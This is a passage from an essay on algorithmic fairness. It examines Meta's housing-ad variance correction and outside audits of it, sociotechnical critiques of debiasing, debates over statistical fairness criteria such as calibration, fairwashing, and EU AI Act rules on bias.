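Outsiders could make such a comparison for Meta, which owns Facebook. In June 2022 the US government sued the company over housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to choose which users saw such ads. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but settled and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

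Under the settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System. For each housing ad, the system compares the demographic makeup of the people who have seen the ad with that of its eligible audience, and changes later delivery to bring the two closer together. If 42% of the eligible audience is Black but Black users account for 62% of the times the ad appears, the system tries to reduce that difference of 20 percentage points, called the "variance." Meta estimates users' race instead of asking for it, so the measurement contains some error.

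The settlement does not require a small variance for every ad. It sets targets for the share of ads that must stay within a limit. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted as reviewer, checked the results. These are its figures for race in one reporting period:

| Largest variance allowed | Target share of ads | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80.1% | 81.3% |
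| 5 points | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta narrowly met its targets, and the reviewer's calculations matched the company's own. The reviewer used data that Meta supplied and had no access to the company's internal tools.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found weaknesses in the targets themselves. Variance is calculated from how often an ad appears, not how many people see it, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

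The targets also give small and large ads equal weight. Using public data on 32,867 political ads, the researchers calculated that a platform could meet an 81% target by correcting all but the largest 19% of ads, yet about 79% of all ad showings would go uncorrected. They did not find that Meta does this, and housing ads may vary less in size.

### What happened when outsiders switched the correction on

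To measure the system's effect, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of ads. The two ads in a pair had the same content and type of audience, but the researchers labelled one as a housing ad, which activates the correction. None of the ads was really about housing, because Meta's rules did not allow housing ads to run without the label. The ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ran for a day on a budget of $20.

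The correction did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 points without the correction and below 10 with it. In 15 of them, it fell below 5. Differences by sex were usually small even without the correction.

But the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The correction tended to make each showing more expensive, so the same budget bought fewer showings. A drop of this size doesn't necessarily reduce an ad's reach in the group that was seeing it less. For example, if an ad reached 620 Black users and 380 white users before the correction, and 400 and 500 after it, the total would fall by 10% but 120 more white users would see the ad.

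Levelling down nevertheless occurred in some pairs. The researchers looked closely at the hair-product ad, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In all three pairs that measured sex, the correction led to fewer men and fewer women seeing the ad. Of the three pairs that measured race, one had fewer viewers in both groups, and another had many fewer in one group without a matching gain in the other. The evidence of levelling down by race is thin because it comes from three small campaigns for one product.

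The experiment has other limits. The ads in each pair went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but competition from other advertisers may have differed between those audiences. The comparison also assumes that the housing label changed nothing else about delivery. Still, the experiment provides much better evidence about causes than the hiring records do, because the researchers controlled which ads received the correction.

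Imana and colleagues also tested whether the loss of reach was avoidable. For each ad, they compared one corrected campaign costing $20 with four separate campaigns costing $5 each, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The divided budget reached more people in every group in the great majority of comparisons, so a fairer distribution did not have to mean a smaller audience. Housing advertisers could not use this method themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from letting them target by protected characteristics, but the researchers suggest that Meta could divide the budgets for them. They also suggest that regulators forbid corrections that reduce the total number of times an ad appears.

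### Corrections without a legal target

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the company would extend the system beyond housing, and it later applied it to ads for jobs and credit. The settlement's targets do not cover those ads. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label and compared the share of its showings that went to Black users:

| Label on the ad | Share shown to Black users |
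|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The researchers estimated that an even distribution would have been about 42%. The voluntary version removed only a small part of the gap and left the variance above the 10 points the settlement allows for most housing ads. The comparison used one product and three audiences, so the exact difference is uncertain. The comparison still suggests that Meta could have corrected job and credit ads much more strongly, since it already did so for housing.

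The legal targets for housing also had an end date. When the Justice Department announced them in January 2023, it said court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. Public evidence about how the system has performed since then is lacking, so nobody outside the company can say whether the correction has lasted.

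## The argument that formal fairness leaves out what matters

Meta's correction evened out who saw housing ads, but it could not change the price of a home or how a landlord treated the people who replied. Critics of debiasing think the same limit applies to it everywhere. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fairness belongs to a whole social arrangement, such as a court system or a hiring process.
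2. Debiasing changes only the model inside that arrangement.
3. Debiasing therefore cannot, by itself, make the arrangement fair.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made the best-known version of this argument in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They wrote that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, and that calling a tool fair or just on its own is a "category error", like asking how much a number weighs. This criticism came from within the field, as co-author Sorelle Friedler was also first author of the 2018 comparison of fairness methods described earlier.

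*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) supports the argument with a thought experiment. Suppose ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts using it to decide on pretrial detention would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, and defendants might still be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Closing a gap between groups would not answer these objections, because they do not depend on comparing groups. Narayanan cites a survey by Stevenson and Mayson (2022), who asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay does grave harm, and the researchers concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention.

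### Five abstraction traps

Abstraction in computer science means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst and colleagues named five mistakes researchers make when they ignore too much.

A designer falls into the framing trap by guaranteeing that a model is fair when someone else makes the decision. The designer of a risk score may guarantee that certain cutoffs keep racial disparity below some limit. But a judge decides who goes to jail, and judges may ignore the score or depart from it more often for one group. Narayanan describes an example from Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after the state introduced risk scores. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Suppose every county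 had released 50% of defendants, and that rural judges now release 70% and urban judges 55%. If 80% of white defendants and 10% of Black defendants live in rural counties, the release rates become 67% for white defendants and 56.5% for Black defendants, even if the score treats both groups identically.

The portability trap is the mistake of reusing a fairness method in a setting with different stakes. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and researchers have designed many fairness methods as modules to attach to any classifier. In a court, a false positive can keep someone locked up. In a first screening of résumés, a false positive makes a little extra work for the employer, while a false negative ends the applicant's chances. A module that equalises false positive rates would therefore address the more serious error in court but the less serious one in hiring. Testing the module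 on new data would not reveal this problem, because the error rates could stay the same even though the errors had different consequences.

In the formalism trap, a researcher treats a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Under US law, failing the four-fifths rule only opens an inquiry. The employer can reply that the test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can then show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. A developer who optimises the ratio of selection rates addresses only the first step. A test can also have a good ratio and still be useless. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI résumé-screening platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

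The ripple effect trap is the failure to notice that a new tool changes how the people around it behave. Criminal punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score is mainly relevant to one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets. Judges who see that score in every case may give this purpose more weight. Equalising the scores between groups would not undo that change, because the change would affect all defendants. Selbst and colleagues raised this only as a possibility, but they had firmer evidence from medicine. A sociologist who watched two hospitals introduce CT scanners saw radiologists and technicians use the machines in an old power struggle.

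Finally, the solutionism trap is the assumption that the remedy must involve technology. Courts use pretrial scores to predict who will miss a hearing. Selbst and colleagues asked whether missing a hearing often reflects poverty. If defendants miss hearings because they cannot afford the journey or a day off work, paying their fares may achieve more than making the predictions fairer.

Researchers can address these criticisms and still use mathematics. Selbst and colleagues recommended including at least one social element in the model, such as how judges respond to scores, and stating clearly which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to the political conditions that shape a design.

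### Equal treatment in an unequal society

A college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores practises formal equality, which means treating people alike if they are alike at the moment of decision. If Black applicants had worse opportunities at school, even an accurate and consistent admissions office will pass that inequality on. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argued that most work on algorithmic fairness has this flaw because it examines decisions in isolation. Green prefers substantive equality, which aims to remove social hierarchies between groups.

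Green therefore proposes that governments reduce both the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm to people whom the decision goes against. Green presents these reforms as a way out of the conflict between fairness criteria. The theorems remain true but matter less. Better schools or housing could bring the groups' base rates closer together, and less severe consequences help even if the rates stay apart. In the earlier example of a risk tool that added 12 months to sentences, one group's non-reoffenders received 3.2 extra months on average because of unequal errors. If the tool added one month, they would receive about eight extra days.

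But a court cannot put off this week's bail hearings until housing policy improves. As long as the tool is in use and base rates differ between groups, someone has to decide how to distribute its errors among those groups.

Hoffmann's *Where Fairness Fails* (2019) argued that fairness research is narrow because of how people think about discrimination. In Green's summary, Hoffmann objected that the research concentrates on bad actors, on one kind of disadvantage at a time and on a limited set of goods. No bad actor was needed for the health algorithm to disadvantage Black patients, and Amsterdam's correction addressed only nationality and only who was investigated.

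Developers can look beyond single attributes by measuring bias against combined groups, such as Black men, wherever they have enough data. Webster cites an experiment by An and colleagues in which several language models scored women higher as job candidates but Black men lower. An and colleagues suspected that debiasing had corrected the obvious gender bias but left stereotypes about combined groups in place.

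Webster takes from Drage and Mackereth the deeper objection that race and gender are systems of power that shape how employers perceive and judge people, not attributes a developer can remove from a file. Deleting a name from a résumé doesn't change the employer's picture of the ideal candidate, and the program compares everyone to that ideal. The objection is persuasive about what deletion leaves behind, but it doesn't follow that deletion achieves nothing. When Wang and colleagues removed race from emergency cases before any model had read them, the racial gap disappeared.

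### Judging the world against an ideal

Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) explains many of these problems with a distinction from political philosophy. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society and judges the real one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theory starts with an injustice people complain of, looks for its causes and asks who ought to correct it. Fazelpour and Lipton regard most fairness metrics as ideal theory on a small scale. Someone who uses demographic parity, for instance, imagines a world where every group has the same success rate and treats any departure from it as something to reduce.

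An ideal of equality between groups misses wrongs that affect all groups equally. A judge who refuses parole to everyone, regardless of the facts, treats all groups identically and violates the rights of many prisoners. The ideal also does not show what caused a gap between groups. In US higher education, Asian students are overrepresented compared with white students, and Black students are underrepresented. Both differences violate demographic parity, but discrimination helps explain the underrepresentation of Black students, while the overrepresentation of Asian students arose despite discrimination. A college therefore has reason to respond to the two differently.

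A correction that ignores causes can harm the people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an earlier study that used admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. It tested methods that equalise admission rates for men and women without using an applicant's sex when deciding. Such methods have to favour applicants who resemble women on paper, for example because they want to study human-computer interaction, and mark down those who resemble men, for example by choosing machine learning. They therefore disadvantaged women applying to the fields with the fewest women, and would have given future applicants a reason to avoid those fields.

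A metric also cannot determine who is responsible for remedying past inequalities. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it said it had chosen for cost and efficiency. According to Narayanan, the service covered less than half as large a share of Black residents as of white residents. Narayanan thinks that choosing them purely to minimise cost was unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities, but that democratic politics, not scholarship, should determine how much of the country's history one company has to make up for. A developer could add a penalty for racial disparity to Amazon's algorithm, but no data would establish how large it should be.

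Fazelpour and Lipton also read the impossibility theorems as proving only that one decision-maker cannot remove every disparity at once, not that fairness is impossible. A decision-maker controls only the predictions, while the groups' circumstances and outcomes come from everyone else's past actions. Fazelpour and Lipton still consider fairness metrics useful for finding disparities that deserve investigation.

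### Where the argument overreaches

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the two premises. Selbst and colleagues compare a model to a mobile phone, which works only with chargers, networks and contracts in place. But if a dead battery is the only fault, a new battery fixes the phone. Similarly, correcting a model can make the whole system fair if the model was the only thing wrong with it. The critics need a further premise, that something else is usually wrong too. This is probably true of most of the systems they discuss, but it is an empirical claim that has to be checked case by case. The main known defect of the American health programme was the quantity its algorithm predicted, whereas Amsterdam's problems went well beyond its model.

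A correction that cannot guarantee fairness may still help, even where much else is wrong. Narayanan, who doubts the value of the whole approach, lists a few cases in which companies or public bodies dealt with a discriminatory algorithm. They include Meta's system for housing ads and a British police force's decision to alter a risk tool that might have flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan adds that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

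The second premise is also less damaging than it sounds, because some of the remedies critics want are changes to the model. Replacing the quantity that the health algorithm predicted was ordinary debiasing, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that remedy by asking what the programme was for, a question critics accuse developers of skipping. More recent proposals go further. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) asks researchers to measure the social conditions behind a disparity instead of relying only on labels such as race. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, attributes much unfairness to the way systems connect people, and recommends changing both the final outcomes and the connections that determine who gets seen and compared.

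### People, coins and rooms

The structural critics hold that closing a gap is not enough for fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that it is often not necessary either.

In Hedden's example, each person randomly receives a weighted coin and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses this chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments. The label is the only relevant fact, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

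Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
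| Heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Of the 11 criteria Hedden examined, it meets only calibration within groups, since people with a score of 0.75 get heads 75% of the time whichever room they are in. The rooms differ on the other criteria because the coins in room A are further from 0.5 and so easier to predict. If the algorithm is fair, as it seems to be, none of the other ten criteria can be necessary for fairness.

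Imposing equalized odds on the two rooms would be perverse. With equal base rates, equalized odds implies equal accuracy, and nobody can predict room B's coins with more than 60% accuracy. A developer would therefore have to reduce accuracy in room A from 80% to 60% or less, which would help no one in room B.

If Hedden is right, a gap that remains after debiasing does not by itself prove unfairness. A medical model might miss more illness in one age group because the illness is harder to see at that age. Hedden accepts that a gap can still be evidence of unfairness, since it may indicate that a model relies on a proxy. Hedden's example also does not count against experiments that change only a person's group, such as those in which researchers change only the name on a résumé. The algorithm in the example would pass such a test, because moving a person to the other room would not change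 its prediction. If a model fails, differences in the groups' underlying odds, like those in the coin example, cannot explain the failure.

Hedden's remedies are closer to those of the structural critics than the example suggests. A city that charges drivers to enter the centre may burden poor commuters. The city could exempt them, but Hedden would rather keep the simple charge and cut taxes for low earners. Likewise, a government can often do more about an unjust outcome by changing its criminal justice system or tax code than by altering a prediction. When such reforms are out of reach, as they often are for a company that sells software, Hedden thinks there is good reason, in at least some cases, to modify an algorithm that is itself fair.

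### Replies to the coin example

One objection to Hedden's example is that nobody has faced discrimination for being in room B. Hedden concedes that real groups differ from rooms, because oppression has shaped people's features and behavior. But Hedden replies that one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to prove that fairness does not always require that criterion.

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) accepts that proof but denies that it covers ordinary machine learning. The number on a coin is a fact about that coin, which someone could establish by tossing it many times. Nobody can measure a defendant's risk of reoffending that way, so a model estimates it from other people's records. The paper compares two car insurers. One sets a driver's premium from her own driving history, the other from accidents involving people of her age and sex. Many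 philosophers think the second practice wrongs her to some degree, because it does not treat her as an individual. Its benefits may outweigh that wrong, but perhaps only if the errors fall proportionately on different groups, which a criterion such as equalized odds might ensure.

The reply reopens the question of which criterion is required, but Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know the answer. Hedden also gave a second version of the example, in which an algorithm predicts something like loan defaults from any features, and people then go to the rooms at random. Such an algorithm could have learned from other people's records, and its error rates could still differ between rooms without the algorithm being unfair to anyone because of their room. A defender of equalized odds therefore has to explain why the criterion applies to some groups and not others. The obvious explanation is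 the groups' history, which error rates do not measure.

Calibration is also disputed. If fairness requires only calibration, a debiasing correction that breaks it to equalise error rates makes a fair model unfair. Hedden offered little positive argument for calibration beyond the intuition that without it, the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds the practical reason that a decision-maker who knows the scores are miscalibrated has an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently by group.

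*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects the calibration requirement because people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of bias, and it concludes that corrections for unequal false positive rates should remain an option. Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that breaking calibration is unfair in some contexts but not in others.

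The philosopher Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacked the intuition itself. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. Suppose an insurer gives the same risk score to equal numbers of three kinds of driver:

| Drivers with the same score | Actual accident rate |
|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 2.5% |
| Young, bad credit | 5% |
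| Old, bad credit | 3.75% |

Young and old drivers both average 3.75%, so the score appears to mean the same thing at any age. But young drivers with bad credit have twice the risk of those with good credit, so the score overstates the risk of a young driver with good credit relative to one with bad credit. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. Hu concludes that calibration cannot guarantee any particular person fair treatment, and that the same is true of every criterion based on group averages. Calibration may still be useful in other ways, such as helping an investigator find unfairness that statistics alone cannot define.

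### When injustice makes the evidence work

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two hypothetical systems for sending out police patrols. One uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to respond to crimes in progress. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where segregation and a lack of investment have led to more violent crime. The camera system seems less objectionable, even though both systems therefore expose innocent residents to more stops and searches.

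Differences in error rates do not explain why the forecasts seem worse than the crime records. The forecasts would still seem worse if the police demanded stronger evidence from the crime records until both systems had the same false positive rate. Two other philosophical accounts also fail to explain the difference, because they apply equally to both systems. Hellman holds that acting on evidence shaped by past injustice can compound that injustice. Lazar and Stone hold that a predictive model is just only if nobody can improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones, a principle that favours better prediction over mere equality.

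Loi and colleagues propose testing evidence by asking whether it would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage of a robbery passes, because a camera would record the robbery in a just city too. Past crime locations mostly fail, because crime in a just city would be spread more evenly, so most past locations would stop predicting future ones. Some crime records still pass, such as those for a busy station or a district full of bars, where crowds would attract thieves in any society. When evidence fails the test, Loi and colleagues advise greater caution about using it to punish or restrict people.

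Debiasing a forecast does not change whether it passes this test, because a forecast with equal error rates still depends on the same history. The test is difficult to apply, however, because nobody can observe the just city, and people who disagree about why crime clusters will disagree about which records pass. A police department would first need a historical and causal account of each neighbourhood, which crime data alone cannot supply.

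## The argument that debiasing diverts attention from better remedies

Some critics think debiasing draws money and attention away from better remedies and makes systems that nobody should have built look acceptable. For example, a police force could spend years equalising the error rates of a crime forecast without asking whether it should forecast crime at all. Because this objection concerns the consequences of debiasing, it could be right even when a correction works as intended.

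Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made this case in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They accepted that bias is real, but thought companies could benefit from discussing it. A company that admits to bias presents it as a defect engineers can repair, and the spread of AI itself goes unchallenged. Researchers and officials then work on the defect, and fewer people ask which systems deserve to be built or who should decide. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Powles also complained of a "rhetorical diversion" in New York City, which had just announced a task force on accountability for automated systems. The experts she had spoken to talked of bringing about a positive future for AI.

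Debiasing diverts attention from better remedies only if people would otherwise have worked on those remedies. It diverts nothing if, for example, a company would otherwise have released the system uncorrected. The argument therefore depends on what companies, researchers and governments would have done instead, which is hard to observe.

### When better accuracy means closer surveillance

Face recognition is the critics' main example. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The obvious remedy is to train the programs on more pictures of darker-skinned women. Powles and Nissenbaum objected that doing this for face recognition helps to perfect a tool of surveillance and may expose minorities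 to more harm.

Suppose police cameras scan 10,000 members of a minority, 100 of whom are on a watch list:

| | People on the list identified | Other people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 60 | 50 |
| After the correction | 95 | 10 |

After the correction, the police stop 40 fewer innocent people and identify 35 more of the people they are looking for. Both changes are welcome if those people are murder suspects. But if the police are looking for people who attended a peaceful protest, the correction removes the protection that the old errors gave some of them. Accuracy figures cannot show why the police are looking for someone.

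The police may also use the system more because of the better figures. If they scan five times as many people, they will wrongly flag 50 again, and will identify 475 people on the list if the same proportion of those scanned are on it. The system would then do no less harm to innocent people overall, even though each scan would be fairer.

But evidence of bias has also helped opponents of face recognition. San Francisco banned its use by city agencies in 2019, partly out of concern that it would worsen racial injustice. IBM released a more accurate version of the program that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested, but it still stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in June 2020. It announced this during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the bias findings were probably not the only reason.

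### European policy and the AI Act

Balayn and Gürses (2021), in *Beyond Debiasing*, applied the diversion argument to European policy. They found that EU documents on AI treated debiasing datasets as the best answer to discrimination and wrongly suggested that a system built on debiased data would not discriminate. They argued that this policy lets the companies that supply AI choose the measure of fairness and the acceptable gap between groups, and so decide what counts as discrimination. It also does not address harms unrelated to such gaps. For example, a hospital that runs its daily work on a large technology company's computers depends on that company however fair the model is.

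European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups that wanted outright bans on some uses of AI, commissioned the report but did not adopt it as its own position. The review of documents shows what officials emphasised in 2021, but not that they would otherwise have chosen stronger measures.

The AI Act, which European Union lawmakers passed in 2024, covers more than bias. It bans some systems altogether, including those that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. In 2026 lawmakers added a ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, so they were evidently still considering whether some systems should exist.

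The Act will require providers of systems it classes as high-risk to have procedures to detect, prevent and correct biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

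Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a screening tool bought in mid-2027 without the Act ever requiring its supplier to check it for bias. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

The law has allowed organisations to collect data for debiasing before requiring them to debias. Under Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, providers and users of AI systems may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article explicitly does not oblige organisations that only use a system,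 or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias.

Balayn and Gürses had warned that collecting such data could increase the surveillance of minorities. A 2017 study they quote found that Jewish and Roma communities generally opposed collecting data on ethnic origin, while organisations representing communities without official recognition were more likely to support it. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that sensitive data still be used only where strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The final text kept the strict necessity condition.

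Balayn and Gürses still wanted governments to measure bias. They recommended independent audits as a first check for the most obvious problems, followed by a broader evaluation of the system and its purpose.

### How an unfair model can look fair

Audits and corrections can make a system acceptable to the public only if people believe the results, and a dishonest company may try to exploit that belief. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave that name to creating the false impression that a model is fair. Many models are too complicated to read, so companies explain them with a simpler model that imitates their decisions, such as a short list of rules. Several lists may imitate a model about equally well, so a company could search for one that looks fair and publish it as the explanation while the original model kept making the decisions.

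The researchers tried this with two models, one trained on 1994 census incomes and the other on COMPAS records that ProPublica collected. They generated many rule lists, kept those with at most half the original model's gap in positive predictions, and chose the one that agreed with the model most often.

| | Census income, by sex | Reoffending, by race |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the model's decisions | 13 points | 17 points |
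| Gap in the explanation's decisions | 5.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Cases in which the two agree | 90.8% | 74.8% |

The reoffending explanation disagreed with its model in a quarter of cases, which might make an auditor suspicious. The census explanation was more convincing, but high agreement is weak evidence that an explanation shows the true gap between groups. Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. An explanation that rejects five of the men the model approved and approves five of the women it rejected agrees with the model in 95% of cases, yet it shows a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

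A company that faces a single complaint has an easier task, because its explanation has to fit only people similar to the complainant. For each of the 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected, the researchers found an explanation that gave the same decision as the model and showed no gap among similar people.

In 2019 the false explanations seemed to fit slightly less well when applied to new people, which offered some hope of detecting them. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, a 2021 follow-up by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, found that the explanations also worked for later decisions and could transfer to other models. It therefore concluded that detection would be difficult in practice, and proposed calculating the range of gaps among all explanations that imitate a model well. If the range is wide, an auditor has little reason to trust any one of them.

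These experiments show what a company could do, but not how many companies do it. An auditor who can run the model on suitable test cases can measure the gap directly, without relying on the explanation. Fairwashing is therefore mainly an argument for giving auditors access to models. It is a weaker argument against debiasing, since a company can publish a false explanation without trying to correct anything.

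Companies can also mislead people with accurate figures. Because fairness criteria conflict, a model that fails one measure may pass another, and a company can choose its measure after seeing the results. Balayn and Gürses add that a company can define the groups in a way that suits it. They cite a study of hiring companies that claimed to be unbiased. Some of these companies used simple definitions, such as treating gender as binary, and did not check for discrimination by disability or social class.

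A company can also make a model look fairer through its choice of test data. Suppose a model's true gap is 10 points and the typical chance error in one test sample is 5 points. About 16% of samples will show a gap below 5 points. A company that tests 20 separate samples has a 97% chance of finding at least one such result, and could publish only that one. Requiring companies to choose the measure, the groups and the test data before testing would prevent this.

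### What practitioners do

Little direct evidence shows that debiasing diverts attention from other remedies. The closest evidence comes from studies of the people who build these systems. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products at 10 major companies and surveyed 267 others across the industry.

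Only 21% of survey respondents said their teams gave fairness high priority, and 36% said it had no priority. Most interviewees received no reward for work on fairness and often did it on their own time. If they had stopped debiasing, probably nobody would have worked on fairness at all, rather than their employers putting the time into deeper reform.

The teams also looked beyond adjusting models. Most interviewees said their teams saw the collection of training data as the most important place to intervene. Some teams changed the product instead. One team's image-captioning program labelled female doctors as nurses, and the team fixed this by replacing both labels with "healthcare professional". Work on bias also led another interviewee, a technical director, to wonder what right the team had to define the future for society, which is the question Powles and Nissenbaum feared such work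 would suppress.

The study is a limited test of whether debiasing diverts attention from better remedies. The researchers deliberately approached teams whose products had received bad publicity for bias, so the participants may have been unusually motivated. They also worked on products that their companies had already decided to build, so the interviews cannot show whether talk of debiasing had made that decision easier.

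A later experiment addressed the question more directly. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues had 30 practitioners develop a model and studied how toolkits of fairness measures and corrections affected their work. They found that the effects could be good or bad, depending heavily on the practitioner and the employer. A stronger test would track a company's budget and staff time before and after it adopted debiasing and compare them with those of similar companies that did not.

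Measuring bias has sometimes helped to end a project. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built a program to rate job applicants and discovered that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made the program neutral towards such terms but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon eventually disbanded the team, partly because of the bias and partly because the program's recommendations were poor in other respects. Amsterdam also stopped its welfare model after a pilot that measured bias.

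In both cases, people tried debiasing, checked the results and gave up the system, which is the opposite of what the diversion argument implies. But a few well-known cases cannot show how often this happens. Companies seldom announce the projects they drop, and they have even less reason to disclose that a fairness report helped them keep a doubtful one.

### What measurement can contribute

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) described several ways technical work can support wider reform. One is diagnosis, where researchers measure a social problem and show how it appears in a technical system. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with the health algorithm that predicted cost, and drew attention to unequal access to care as well as to the algorithm.

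Another role is rebuttal, in which researchers use technical arguments to show what technology cannot do. For example, the theorems on conflicting fairness criteria can be used against anyone who promises a risk score that is fair by every measure, and a mathematical proof is harder to dismiss than a political objection. Abebe and colleagues acknowledged that a focus on computing can become excessive, but they argued that the same research can support either repairing a system or opposing it, depending on who uses it and how.

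This reply is a strong argument against the claim that all technical work on bias is a distraction, but a weaker defence of debiasing itself, because diagnosis and rebuttal require people to measure bias but not to correct it.

### Whether people are easier to correct

Other defenders compare algorithms with the people they replace. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination by an algorithm can be easier to prove than discrimination by a person. A manager who rejects an applicant may hide the reason or not know it. An investigator can examine an algorithm's training data and the quantity the algorithm predicts, then change one feature of an application and see whether the decision changes. Such tests depend on rules that make companies keep records and open them to investigators. Without that access, an outsider may see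 only explanations that a company can falsify.

In a 2019 column in The New York Times, Mullainathan drew on his experience investigating bias in both people and algorithms. In an earlier study, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers thousands of fictitious résumés and found that applicants with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. That took months of covert work. With the health algorithm, the researchers could in effect test what it would do with each patient, as many times as they liked. Mullainathan thought algorithmic bias was also easier to fix, since a company can update software, while nobody knows how to reliably change people's minds.

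An easy correction can still go unused, as may have happened with the health algorithm. One update to a widely used algorithm can help millions of patients, but one badly chosen target can harm as many.

The comparison with people depends on what would replace the corrected algorithm:

| Task | Likely alternative | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening welfare applications in Amsterdam | Caseworkers | They wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often |
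| Choosing patients for extra care | The algorithm that predicts cost | It ranks Black patients below equally sick white ones |
| Screening job applicants | Recruiters | In the field experiment on age, employers called back older applicants less often |
| Scanning crowds for faces | No scanning on that scale | Most people pass unidentified |

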